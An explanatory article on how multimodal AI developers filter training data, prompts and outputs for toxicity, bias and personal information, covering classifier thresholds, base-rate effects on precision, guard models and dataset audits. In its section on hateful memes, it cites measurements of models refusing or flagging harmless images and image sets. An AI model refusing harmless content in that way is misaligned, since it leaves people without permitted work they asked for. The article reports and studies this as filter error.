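# Safety filtering of training data and outputs in multimodal AI models: toxicity, bias and personal information

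## What safety filtering is and where it happens

Safety filtering is the use of automated checks to keep unwanted material out of an AI model's training data and away from its users. Before training a multimodal model, which handles images and text together, developers apply a training-data filter to remove unwanted items from the dataset. Once the model is in use, a prompt filter checks the user's request before the model generates anything, and an output filter checks what the model has generated before the user sees it.

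Safety filtering has three aims. The first is to reduce toxic content, meaning sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful material as defined by a stated policy. The second is to reduce bias in how groups of people appear. The third is to reduce exposure of personal information, meaning information that identifies a person or can be linked to one, such as a face, a name or an address. Developers use the same tools for all three, but the tools work best for toxicity, because a filter usually examines one item at a time and only toxicity can reliably be judged that way.

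### The models

The oldest of the relevant models match images with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts until an image and its own caption yield similar numbers, while an image and another image's caption do not. CLIP can measure how well an image and a text match, but it cannot generate either. Its ability to measure this match has made it a standard component of other systems, including many safety filters.

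Assistants that read images are language models with an added component that converts a picture into a form the model can process alongside words. The user supplies a photograph and a question, and the assistant answers in text. Image generators, such as Stable Diffusion or OpenAI's DALL·E 2, produce pictures from text. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers, which guide the creation of the picture. Some newer models do both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a single model that takes in text, images, audio and video and returns both pictures and text.

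How much a model depends on data filtering varies with where its data comes from. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) compares the published recipes of eleven models. All five image generators had a filter for toxic images, since generators need enormous quantities of raw web data. The paper recorded no safety filter for the early assistants LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Such assistants often learned from smaller, curated collections and got their language ability from an existing language model. This difference probably applies more to research prototypes than to commercial products. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers a large commercial assistant, lists the removal of pornographic, violent and illegal material from the training data.

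### From a web page to a training set

Suppose a web page contains a photograph, probably with alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, copies the page. A dataset builder later extracts the image's address and alt text from the archive and uses the alt text as a caption. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the route that personal information takes from a website to a web archive, then to a table of links, a downloaded dataset and finally a model.

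The best-documented example of this half of the process is CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for a research competition in which entrants try to choose the subset that trains the best CLIP-style model. The team extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of link and caption from every Common Crawl archive from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download some 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion.

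Two toxicity filters came next. Detoxify, a language model that scores text for obscenity, threats, insults and similar content, checked the captions. The other filter checked the images for sexually explicit content, using CLIP's numerical representation of each image. If either filter flagged the caption or image, the whole pair was discarded. Together, the filters removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs, leaving 13.6 billion.

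The team then removed images that closely matched those in the tests used to score entrants' models. This step was meant to prevent inflated scores from models that had already seen the test images, and had nothing to do with safety. It left 13.1 billion pairs, from which the team drew 12.8 billion at random. The toxicity filters therefore account for a little over three billion of the four billion pairs removed between download and release.

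Images containing faces stayed in the collection. A face detector marked the position of each face it found, and the download software blurs those areas by default. In the team's experiments, blurring barely affected the performance of CLIP-style models. The team warned that it could do more damage to an image generator, which may need to learn what faces look like.

CommonPool, the dataset Gadre and colleagues released, is a table that contains no images. Each row holds a link to an image, a caption and other data, such as the image's size, the positions of faces and a digital fingerprint that shows whether the linked file has changed. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool runs a program that downloads the images from their original websites. If an owner takes an image offline, later downloads won't include it, but people who already have copies keep them. Hong and colleagues point out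 that whoever downloads the images can choose whether to blur the faces.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The toxicity filters in CommonPool are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Such a classifier gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more likely the item seems to belong to the unwanted category. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter removes or blocks the item. For captions, Gadre and colleagues set it at 0.1 in each of Detoxify's seven categories, after trying several values and looking through samples. Some toxic captions still got through, particularly those with innuendo, acronyms or a mix of languages, but a lower threshold would have discarded many more harmless ones.

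Recall, precision and the false positive rate describe how well such a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging can only add to the items flagged, so recall and the false positive rate rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the material before filtering.

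CommonPool's face detector illustrates the difference between precision and recall, though it detects visible faces rather than harmful content. On a sample of 3,293 images, its recall was about 91% and its precision about 76%. This means it missed at least one face in roughly one in eleven of the images with visible faces, and about a quarter of the images it flagged were mistakes. The team reasonably cared far more about recall, since blurring an object mistaken for a face doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

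Developers who filter for toxicity often choose to remove too much rather than too little. OpenAI said in 2022 that, when preparing the data for DALL·E 2, it set its thresholds to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, even if that meant losing many innocent ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model more later with additional data, but that making it forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

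### From training to the user's screen

After training a model on the filtered data, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. MiniGPT-4, for instance, had a final round of training on only about 3,500 image-text pairs, which its developers had cleaned with the help of ChatGPT and human checkers. Fine-tuning can make generated pictures look better or answers more useful, and it can teach a model to decline certain requests. If the training-data filter missed a photograph, any effect the photograph had on the model can no longer be removed by deleting the file.

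The remaining checks apply to users' requests and the outputs they receive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which documents a product from September 2026, describes a typical sequence. A language model first refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, then examines the text and any picture the user has uploaded, and can stop the process before generation starts. After the image generator makes the picture, the same safety model examines it, and the user sees the picture only if it passes. Human reviewers are involved later and only in some cases. OpenAI describes using them, together with automated systems, to look for patterns of biological misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved.

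People make few of these decisions directly because there are too many images to review. Someone who judged one image every second, day and night, would need more than 500 years to review CommonPool's 16.8 billion downloads. Outputs are also too numerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with its tools, or roughly 6,600 a second. People mostly contribute indirectly, by writing the policy, labelling the examples from which a classifier learns, and inspecting samples of its decisions. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI began with a few hundred examples for each category and then had people label further images that the classifier was likely to get wrong.

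The prompt filter, the safety model and the output filter are all separate from the image generator. This arrangement works as long as the developer runs the whole system on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it on their own machine. The weights reflect the training data and any fine-tuning but do not include the separate checks, and people who download them may or may not add their own.

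OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* presents a set of open models for judging content against a written policy, and advises against using them as chatbots. OpenAI tested them as chatbots anyway, because it could not prevent people from using them that way. Developers of open-weight image generators also cannot control how people use their models. Training-data filtering therefore matters more for these models than for hosted ones, because it is one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads the model.

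### An item, a collection and a relation

Most of these filters return a decision on one item, or on one caption with its picture. This is often enough for toxicity, because the evidence is mostly in the item itself. For example, a moderator with a policy on graphic violence can decide whether a photograph of a severe injury falls under it without knowing what else is in the dataset. Some cases are harder, such as a news report that quotes a slur to condemn it, and policies differ.

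Bias is a property of a collection. OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical dataset made up of equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the result is two-thirds cats, and a generator trained on it will tend to draw too many of them. Inspecting each photograph individually would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's remedy corrects the balance across the whole set by giving every remaining dog photograph double weight in training.

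Privacy depends on the relation between an item and a person. The same portrait may appear on a company's staff page with the employee's full agreement and next to a home address on a site the employee has never heard of. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whom the information is about, from the data uploader, who put it online. The subject may not know about the upload or have consented to it. The pixels don't show which of these situations applies, and CommonPool's table has no column for it.

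A photograph can pass a toxicity filter and still raise concerns about bias or privacy. For example, a picture might show a patient sitting up in a hospital bed, with a caption that gives the patient's full name. It contains no nudity or blood and the caption is polite, so a well-functioning toxicity filter correctly lets it through. The picture may still be unrepresentative, for instance if nearly all the patients in the dataset are elderly or white, but one would have to count the other hospital pictures to know. It may also be a serious breach of privacy if a member of staff leaked it, or no breach at all if the patient posted it to thank the nurses. Blurring the face would help somewhat if the picture was leaked, but the caption would still contain the name.

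Gadre and colleagues anticipated a similar problem, acknowledging that people's medical images might have reached the web, and so CommonPool, without consent. They named two safeguards, the toxicity filters and the face blurring. The toxicity filters don't help this patient, because the picture is not toxic. Hong and colleagues describe a real case in which someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". A person who makes such a request knows about the relation that the filter cannot detect, but must first find the picture among billions.

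## How a classifier becomes a filter

A filter starts as a written description of what it should catch. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI wrote a specification covering graphic violence and sexual content before it gathered its first few hundred examples. Later rounds of labelling used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which images people label next. If people had labelled images at random from the hundreds of millions of unlabelled ones, most of their effort would have gone to images that did little to improve the classifier.

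OpenAI chose images for people to label in two ways. One was meant to reduce false alarms. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly every unsafe image, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labels gave the classifier examples of images it had wrongly flagged as violent or sexual. The labellers also saw less disturbing material than they would have with a stricter threshold. This method could not find the unsafe images that the classifier missed.

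To find unsafe images that the classifier tended to pass, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested them on the parts they had not seen. It then searched the unlabelled collection for pictures similar to the ones it found, and people labelled those too. OpenAI ran the finished classifier over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall. To check the effect, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it. OpenAI gave no figure for the classifier's recall.

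A search for lookalikes starts from unsafe images that are already labelled. If the first few hundred examples leave out a type of violence, the search may never find it. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested this problem on text, using a target class that made up about 1% of the material and starting examples that omitted known subgroups. On news articles, almost every active learning method found the missing subgroup. On hate speech, methods that select the items whose classification is least certain for people to label found less of the missing subgroups than random sampling did, and a more successful method still found only 55%. The overall scores did not show these differences.

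Rare categories make labelling hard in other ways. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a text classifier that OpenAI built for user prompts, of which only 0.04% involved self-harm. Using active learning, OpenAI found up to 22 times as many examples of rare categories. Measuring how often labellers agreed with an auditor overall was nearly useless for checking their work, because a labeller who marked everything harmless would agree almost every time. Auditors instead checked, for each category, ten items that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired.

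### Precision depends on the base rate

A developer who knows a classifier's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate can calculate its precision. Of all the items checked, the share that is both harmful and flagged equals the base rate times the recall. The share that is harmless and flagged equals the rest of the material times the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

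precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a developer has one billion training images, of which 1.2% are unsafe, and a classifier with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The error rates are made up. The 1.2% comes from *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge to check 7.94 million AI-generated images and found 96,000 unsafe. The share in a web collection could be quite different.

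The billion images include 12 million unsafe ones, and the filter removes 11.4 million of them. It also removes 49.4 million harmless images, or 5% of the 988 million. Only 18.75% of the 60.8 million images it removes are unsafe. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 likewise removed mostly harmless images. The example filter still reduces the unsafe share from 1 in 83 to about 1 in 1,565.

Now suppose the developer uses the same classifier and threshold to check a million generated images, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe.

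| | Training images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unsafe items | 12,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe items caught | 11,400,000 | 950 |
| Unsafe items missed | 600,000 | 50 |
| Harmless items flagged | 49,400,000 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 18.75% | 1.9% |

The output filter blocks about 53 harmless pictures for every unsafe one. If it screened the 4 billion pictures that people make with OpenAI's tools each week, it would block roughly 200 million harmless ones. Losing 5% of the harmless training images may be tolerable, because more than 900 million remain. But when the filter blocks a harmless output, someone who made a reasonable request gets nothing. The output filter therefore needs a higher threshold than the training data filter.

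For at least half of the flags to be correct, recall must be at least (1 − base rate) / base rate times the false positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives a general limit of this kind for tools that predict violent crime. When 1 item in 1,000 is unsafe, the factor is 999, so with 95% recall the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%. Raising the threshold that far would usually lower recall, so a developer may also need a better classifier.

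Precision falls as harmful items become rarer. People easily miss this when they judge a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a fraud detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% if 0.1% are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports the same effect in real measurements. One detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two collections in which most items were positive. On a third collection, where only 10.5% of items were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted.

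### The case for removing too much

OpenAI preferred recall because, it argued, developers can add data later and models do not easily forget what they have learned. Some evidence supports both claims, though adding data later has drawbacks.

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, ended up testing the first claim. It filtered the training data for version 2.0 with a classifier that estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. The threshold was 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, a page that documents the model. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that this drastically reduced the number of people in the dataset, and users found it harder to generate them. The company raised the threshold to 0.98 and trained the model further. One version took 220,000 extra steps, after an original 1.4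 million. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, so it seems possible to restore a missing ability without starting again. The company also said that the looser filter still removed adult content, but it published no measurement, and a threshold of 0.98 removes only the images that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe.

Adding data can also undo some of the filter's benefit, even when the new data is clean. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on a small set of attractive pictures that had passed four automated safety checks. In a test where nine out of ten prompts were requests for unsafe content, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for a model originally trained without any images flagged as unsafe. The team suggests that the model may simply have become better at producing realistic pictures of every kind.

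The same experiment offers some support for the claim that forgetting is hard. Models that had seen unsafe images in training also produced more unsafe images after the team fine-tuned them on safe ones, and they remained less safe than the filtered model. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. But the team used ordinary fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how well methods designed to erase a concept would work.

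Even if both claims hold, they don't justify unlimited caution. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model only on images that all four judges considered safe. This stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the images but reduced the share of unsafe outputs only from 16.6% to 13.6%. OpenAI later relaxed its general filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for especially serious material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave the company more training data and reduced the filters' disproportionate removal of images of women.

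### Setting the threshold

Many safety classifiers flag anything that scores above 0.5, but this threshold is arbitrary. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, tried a range of thresholds. For two widely used models, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, F1, which combines precision and recall, peaked at around 0.1.

A classifier's score can be read as the probability that an item is harmful only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can be good at telling harmful items from harmless ones and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models it compared but gave less reliable confidence scores. Calibration errors matter most when a developer uses an extreme threshold, because the classifier's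 confident mistakes still fall on the wrong side of it.

A developer can also choose an acceptable false positive rate first and then measure recall at that rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a text safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At the default threshold, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With false positives limited to 1%, its recall fell to 13.8%. A version that answered without reasoning had 40.0% recall at the same limit, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy. Reasoning tended to make the classifier more certain, including when it was wrong. In one case, the estimated chance that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the classifier reasoned.

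*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in a model that judges both images and text. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold hardly changed anything. Na's own classifier gives a verdict without reasoning and produces more intermediate scores, which also makes it possible to pass uncertain cases to a person or a slower model. When it handed over the half of all cases it was least sure about, its error rate on the remaining images fell from 20.1% to 8.4%.

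The best threshold for a classifier may not be the best for the system around it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a text filter, a threshold of 0.60 gave the best F1 for classifying prompts, but 0.74 was best for the whole system's decisions. Raising the threshold let harder cases from one benchmark through much more often, while the system rarely answered harmful requests from another benchmark across a wide range of thresholds.

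Developers look at examples near a threshold as well as the numbers, because the numbers alone don't show what kind of content it removes. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) sorted pictures in *MONET*, an open dataset of about 104 million images, into bands by score. Just above one detector's threshold, they found mostly mild or harmless images, with nudity typically in sculptures and paintings. A developer who wants the model to learn about art might reasonably raise the threshold to keep them.

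### Other kinds of detector

The simplest alternative to a trained classifier is a list of forbidden words, which a program can check against captions or prompts with very little computation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list for text data, designed to catch all 230 unwanted documents in a labelled sample while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also caught many technical documents and articles about science, software and the military. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a two-stage version, in which a classifier reviews any document with at least two listed terms. This reduced false positives but let more unwanted documents through. A word list can filter images only by their captions, and Aubin and colleagues found that web captions sometimes don't describe what is in the picture at all.

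Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. An exact fingerprint changes if the file changes at all, so many systems use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Aubin and colleagues used one to find duplicates. Their program shrinks each image to 32 by 32 grey pixels, keeps only its coarsest patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 64 ones and zeros. Two images match if few of these digits differ. The method can miss altered copies and sometimes matches unrelated pictures with the same layout, such as a bee and a coffee mug on plain backgrounds. As a safety filter, hash matching can find copies of images that someone has already identified as harmful, but it cannot recognise new ones.

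Detectors based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that models such as CLIP produce for images, can recognise new material. A small classifier learns which embeddings correspond to unwanted content. CommonPool's image filter works this way, and so did the filter that OpenAI built to check DALL·E 3's outputs for sexual content. OpenAI first labelled its training images by whether their prompts were unsafe, but unsafe prompts often led to safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. The classifier also tended to miss pictures with only a small offensive area. After OpenAI trained it on composite images with small offensive areas, it caught 64.1% of 64 difficult images, up from 48.4%. Checking three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the centre raised this to 78.1%.

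Guard models are language or vision-language models trained to check content against a written safety policy. They can use more context than a small classifier, and some let a developer change the policy without training a new model. They can also provide a score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard model that compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word of its answer and flags the item if the probability of "unsafe" reaches an adjustable threshold.

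The disadvantage is computing time. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, suggests using a small guard model in a live product and a larger, slower one for cleaning data, when no user is waiting. Speed still matters for web-scale datasets. The reasoning guard that Na tested took about 10 seconds per verdict, so a single graphics processor checking a billion items one at a time would take about 320 years. Na's faster model would take about five years, including the extra time for images.

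Developers can also combine several detectors and remove an item if any of them flags it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used two because one was trained on a broad range of morally objectionable images that included little explicit nudity. Aubin and colleagues used three for MONET and removed 1.19 million images, about 1% of those they checked. They then inspected the nearest neighbours of some known explicit images and found no other harmful images.

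Such a union catches at least as many harmful images as any single member, but it also wrongly flags at least as many harmless ones. If three detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag 14.3% of harmless images. In the example of a billion training images, they would remove about 141 million harmless images, compared with 49.4 million for one detector. Other ways of combining detectors can have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of the images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

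## What counts as toxic content

Whether an image counts as toxic depends on the policy being applied. One company may allow a photograph of someone smoking cannabis while another prohibits it. A useful policy lists subjects, such as violence, and explains which ways of showing them are acceptable.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy of this kind and a guard model that applies it. Each of the policy's nine categories lists what an image should not contain and what it can contain.

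| Category | Forbidden, for example | Allowed, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, humiliation, harassment | Demeaning people for their race, religion or disability | Education about discrimination |
| Violence, harm or cruelty | People planning or committing violence | Historical events involving violence |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit images | Sex education, affection between people |
| Nudity | Visible genitals or nipples | Artistic nudity without them, education about the body |
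| Criminal planning | Encouraging theft or kidnapping | Crime prevention |
| Weapons or substance abuse | Illegal drug use, promotion of alcohol or tobacco | Legal and safe use of weapons, facts about legal drugs |
| Self-harm | Romanticising suicide | Statistics, sources of help |
| Animal cruelty | Explicit cruelty | General information about cruelty |
| Disasters or emergencies | People killed or hurt in a disaster | Respectful news coverage |

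The guard model LlavaGuard reads the policy along with each image and returns a rating, a category and a short explanation. A developer can move an item from the forbidden list to the allowed one, or switch off a whole category. To learn to follow such changes, the model trained on images that broke the default policy, with a statement added to allow the category in question and the correct answer changed from unsafe to safe. The larger version of LlavaGuard scored 90 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy with success on these altered policies. ImageGuard, another guard model, scored 27 because it barely adapted to them. LlavaGuard's training and test images came from the same collection, which probably helped it.

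An image can show a sensitive subject without breaking the policy. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it placed about 105,000 in one of the nine categories but rated only 20,000 as unsafe. In the category for weapons and substance abuse, it rated 11,000 of 36,000 images as unsafe. A filter that removed the whole category would have discarded about 25,000 acceptable images.

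### Toxic, illegal, offensive and explicit

Toxic content and illegal content only partly overlap. LlavaGuard's default policy forbids promoting alcohol, which adults can legally buy in most countries. An unlicensed copy of a photograph of a vase may infringe copyright, but it falls under none of the policy's nine categories.

Policies usually forbid only some offensive content. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Under this definition, insulting a celebrity for some other reason is not hate speech, and neither is attacking a terrorist group. The team decided against a separate class for offensive content, arguing that its boundary with hate speech would be murky. *Beyond Hate* (2026) draws a similar distinction, between uncivil and intolerant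 speech in memes. A single "hateful" label makes it difficult for a developer to remove attacks on groups but keep rude jokes.

Explicit content shows nudity or sex openly, whether or not a policy forbids it. Many image filters detect only this kind of content. Helff and colleagues evaluated two publicly available classifiers for "not safe for work" images on their nine-category test. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe images, was 50.4% and 51.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The classifiers rated nearly everything except nudity and pornography as safe, including violence and animal cruelty.

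### Hard cases

LlavaGuard's nudity category allows educational content about the body but forbids visible nipples, and it has no rule for which clause takes priority. A photograph of a breast examination in a medical textbook therefore satisfies one clause and breaks the other. Breastfeeding is even harder to classify, because a family photograph may show a nipple without being educational or artistic. The policy doesn't mention breastfeeding and, read literally, would forbid many such pictures. A developer who wants to keep them would need to add an exception.

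A war photograph of soldiers firing on a crowd shows people committing violence, which the policy forbids, but it may also document a historical event, which the policy allows. The same photograph could illustrate a news report or a post celebrating the killings. LlavaGuard receives the image without its caption or the page around it, so it may be unable to distinguish between these uses.

A photograph of a swastika on a uniform in a museum should fall under the exception for education about hate. But if someone crops the photograph to the armband, the filter's input no longer includes the glass case and label that show the uniform is in a museum.

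Some people reclaim an old slur against their own group and use it with affection or pride. LlavaGuard's policy forbids "hateful, derogatory, or demeaning sentiments", so friendly use should be acceptable, but the word alone doesn't show who used it or with what sentiment. Kiela and colleagues removed all memes containing slurs from their dataset because they considered slurs a text-only problem, so the dataset can't show how well a detector handles reclaimed slurs.

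Exceptions for education, news and art are hard to apply because they depend on an item's purpose as well as on what it shows.

### Harm in the combination of image and text

A picture and its words can each be harmless alone but harmful together. Kiela and colleagues give the example of "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk.

If a developer filters images and captions separately and discards a pair when either filter flags it, as CommonPool's builders did, no choice of thresholds removes the skunk meme without also removing at least one harmless pair. An image filter that flags the skunk also removes the same picture with a caption about how skunks smell, and a text filter that flags the meme's sentence also removes the same words on a picture of roses.

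The Hateful Memes dataset tests whether models can detect hateful content that depends on the combination of image and text. Annotators started with memes from public social media groups in the United States and rebuilt them with licensed stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they tried to find a replacement image or text that made it harmless. The dataset has 10,000 memes, and these harmless variants make up 40% of the test set.

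Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A classifier given only the image reached about 53%, and one given only the text reached 63%. Averaging the scores of an image classifier and a text classifier also gave 63%, so adding the image score hardly helped. The best model that processed image and text together reached 69%, compared with 85% for trained people. The team designed the test to be difficult, and it doesn't measure how common such memes are in ordinary data.

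Detection has improved since 2020, but unevenly. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guard models on several image tests and reports a best F1 of about 0.87 on Hateful Memes. Other recent models do much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that one open vision-language model caught only about a third of hateful memes. Qwen2-7B, also an open model, correctly described a meme about a family trip in Mexico but missed its cruel irony. Many dataset filters rely on CLIP, but *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) found that its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A small trained addition raised it to 0.66, still below the 0.75 of the best model from 2020, though the test images may have differed.

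A simpler check may block a meme's image or text before a more capable model can assess the two together. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, sent about 500 of the memes to an OpenAI model, which refused to process 144. When they sent only the images from those 144 memes, the model refused half of them, including a popular joke format with a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio. The researchers attributed the remaining refusals to the text, but they never tested the text alone, so the combination could have caused some of them.

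An innocuous image and an innocuous question can also become unsafe together, and *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) collects such cases. The same can happen with several images. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of three pictures, one of scattered pills, one of an empty medicine bottle and one of a man lying down, which together suggest a suicide.

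Lv and colleagues tested detectors on 287 harmful sets of this kind and 287 safe ones. Moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. These services take one image at a time, so the team joined each set into a single picture, which may have lowered the services' scores. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that received the images separately, caught under 6%. Among large general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 caught 76%, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, though Claude also wrongly flagged about a third of the safe sets.

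The comparison may favour the large models, because the team accepted some labels automatically when those same three models agreed. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that current AI can recognise much of this harm and that the cheaper moderation tools people use often miss it.

### What filters have found in real datasets

Early audits of web-scale data concentrated on the datasets of LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open collections of image links and captions. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) found pornography, misogyny and racist stereotypes in LAION-400M. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) found a higher rate of hateful captions in the larger LAION-2B than in LAION-400M. It also found that a filter for explicit images left hateful text behind.

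Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, checked the 558,000 image-text pairs used in the first stage of training LLaVA. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images, and Command R+, a language model, reviewed LlavaGuard's written verdicts and confirmed 7,111 of them. The team also flagged 892 captions that Toxic-BERT, a text classifier, rated as toxic with more than 80% confidence. CommonPool's builders used a much lower threshold, 0.1, for a closely related classifier, so Kanjula and colleagues probably left in many milder captions.

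Of the 7,531 pairs the team removed, 472 had both a flagged image and a flagged caption. Another 420 had only a flagged caption, so an image filter alone would have missed them. Checking images and captions separately could not reliably find pairs that were harmful only in combination. The team left a human check of the removals for future work, so the number of mistakes is unknown.

Aubin and colleagues started with 121.1 million images when they filtered MONET for safety. They dropped 1.29 million LAION images that were missing from Re-LAION, a vetted version of LAION-5B that LAION released after researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in the original. Their three detectors removed another 1.19 million, leaving 118.6 million.

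All three detectors look for explicit content, and one of them is the classifier that scored 50.4% in the test by Helff and colleagues. The team's nearest-neighbour check also started from explicit images, so it was unlikely to find violent or hateful ones. MONET probably contains much less nudity and pornography than its sources, but these checks provide little evidence about other toxic content.

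| Dataset | Amount checked | Share flagged or removed | What the checks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 16.8 billion pairs | 19% | Explicit images, toxic captions |
| MONET | 121.1 million images | 2.1% | Explicit images, images missing from Re-LAION |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million images | 1.5% | LlavaGuard's nine categories |
| LLaVA's first-stage data | 558,000 pairs | 1.3% | LlavaGuard's nine categories, toxic captions |

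The shares flagged as toxic reflect the dataset builders' choices as well as the content, so they don't show that CommonPool was about fourteen times as toxic as LLaVA's data. CommonPool's builders used a low threshold for captions and started with raw web data. Aubin and colleagues discarded most of their web images for being too small or unattractive before they looked for unsafe ones.

### Who writes the policy

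The people who build a filter often also write its policy. Kiela and colleagues worked at Facebook, and their definition of hate speech resembles the company's community standards. OpenAI and Stability AI set the rules for their own training-data filters and later loosened them. These decisions were voluntary, and neither company committed to a published limit on how much toxic content could remain.

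*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a Chinese national standard for public generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer repeats the check after collection and then filters all the data that remains.

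The standard's assessment method requires people to examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. At least 10% of the data must also be checked with keyword lists or classifiers, with a pass rate of at least 98%. For the finished model, at least 90% of sampled outputs must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from blocking everything sensitive.

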